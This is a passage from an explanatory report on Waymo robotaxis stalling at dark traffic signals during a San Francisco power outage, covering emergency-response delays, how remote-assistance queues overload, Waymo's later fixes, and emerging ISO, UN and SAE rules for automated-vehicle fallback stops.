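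The cars made 1,593 stops, almost two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and from which they could not proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that this total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Stopped cars also obstructed public transport in seven incidents, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

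Emergency dispatchers, who were handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while SFMTA found at least four and considers its own figures too low because staff put emergency work before record-keeping. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo car near the burning substation soon after 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the cars were already causing some obstruction despite their good early record at dark signals. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because suspending them did not immediately clear the streets.

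### When every car asks for help at once

One car can sensibly ask for help at a dark traffic signal, because a wrong decision could cause a serious crash, while a short wait does little harm. This approach fails when hundreds of cars need an answer at once, because a company normally employs only enough staff to handle requests that arrive at different times.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 800 cars asks for help once every four hours and that each request takes an agent one minute to answer. That makes 200 requests an hour. Five agents can answer 300 an hour, so most cars wait only briefly. If a power cut makes each car ask once an hour, 800 requests arrive in the first hour and 500 are still unanswered when it ends. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 100 minutes. In practice the queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car makes no new requests. However,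 each waiting car may be blocking a lane.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests that companies may need to free particular cars first. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until the one in front has gone. He also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays much worse than a shortage of staff would.

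Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the overload, although the software determined how often the cars sent requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo and the city agreed that they rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

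Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This reduces human checking, but the software's reports of dark signals are also more reliable during a power cut. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the software mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. Its reports of dark signals are then right only about half the time, so it makes sense to ask a person. In a power cut that has switched off nine signals in ten, the same reports are right more than 99.99% of the time. Remote staff can also give wrong answers, as happened with the school bus on East Oltorf Street.

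The new system still depends on Waymo learning about the power cut and being able to contact its cars. Smith notes that if wireless communication had also failed, the cars could have received no remote help. SFMTA raises the prospect of a major earthquake and wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. A car that can leave a junction without a connection would need less of this planning, but it would have to rely entirely on its own perception.

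### What the rules require

Keser and Knoll write that ISO/PAS 8800:2024, ISO's document on machine learning in road vehicles, explicitly calls for monitoring at run time. The specification is voluntary. ISO 23793-1 sets out test procedures for the two simplest minimal risk manoeuvres but, according to iTeh Standards, does not cover how the car detects that it needs one.

The United Nations has gone further towards binding rules. In June 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations approved a regulation on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to enter into force about a month later, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries that are party to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation, numbered 185, will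 take effect at the end of January 2027. The United States is not a party to that agreement, so the regulation will not bind robotaxi companies there. A parallel text exists under a 1998 agreement that the United States has joined, but each country decides whether to adopt the text.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human, have their safety management audited, and record safety-relevant data. They will also have to monitor and report on how vehicles perform after approval, which is different from runtime monitoring. A co-chair of the drafting group explains, in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, that the regulation relies more on safety management, a documented safety argument and reports from the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

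The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition" for the fallback. According to a summary of proposed guidance by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation specifies when a car must reach this condition but not how, or where it should end up. Options include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. This flexibility is sensible, since the best place to stop depends on the road and on what has failed. However, Smith wants a minimum standard for such stops. He says a system that just pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3 instead of level 4.

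In April 2026, SAE raised a related problem with the draft text. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) points out that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not it has a user who can take over. Manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach the required stopped condition, but SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that this duty does not cover a car that stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. If the final text keeps that gap, regulators could receive reports of cars that failed to stop but not of every car that stopped where it blocked an ambulance.
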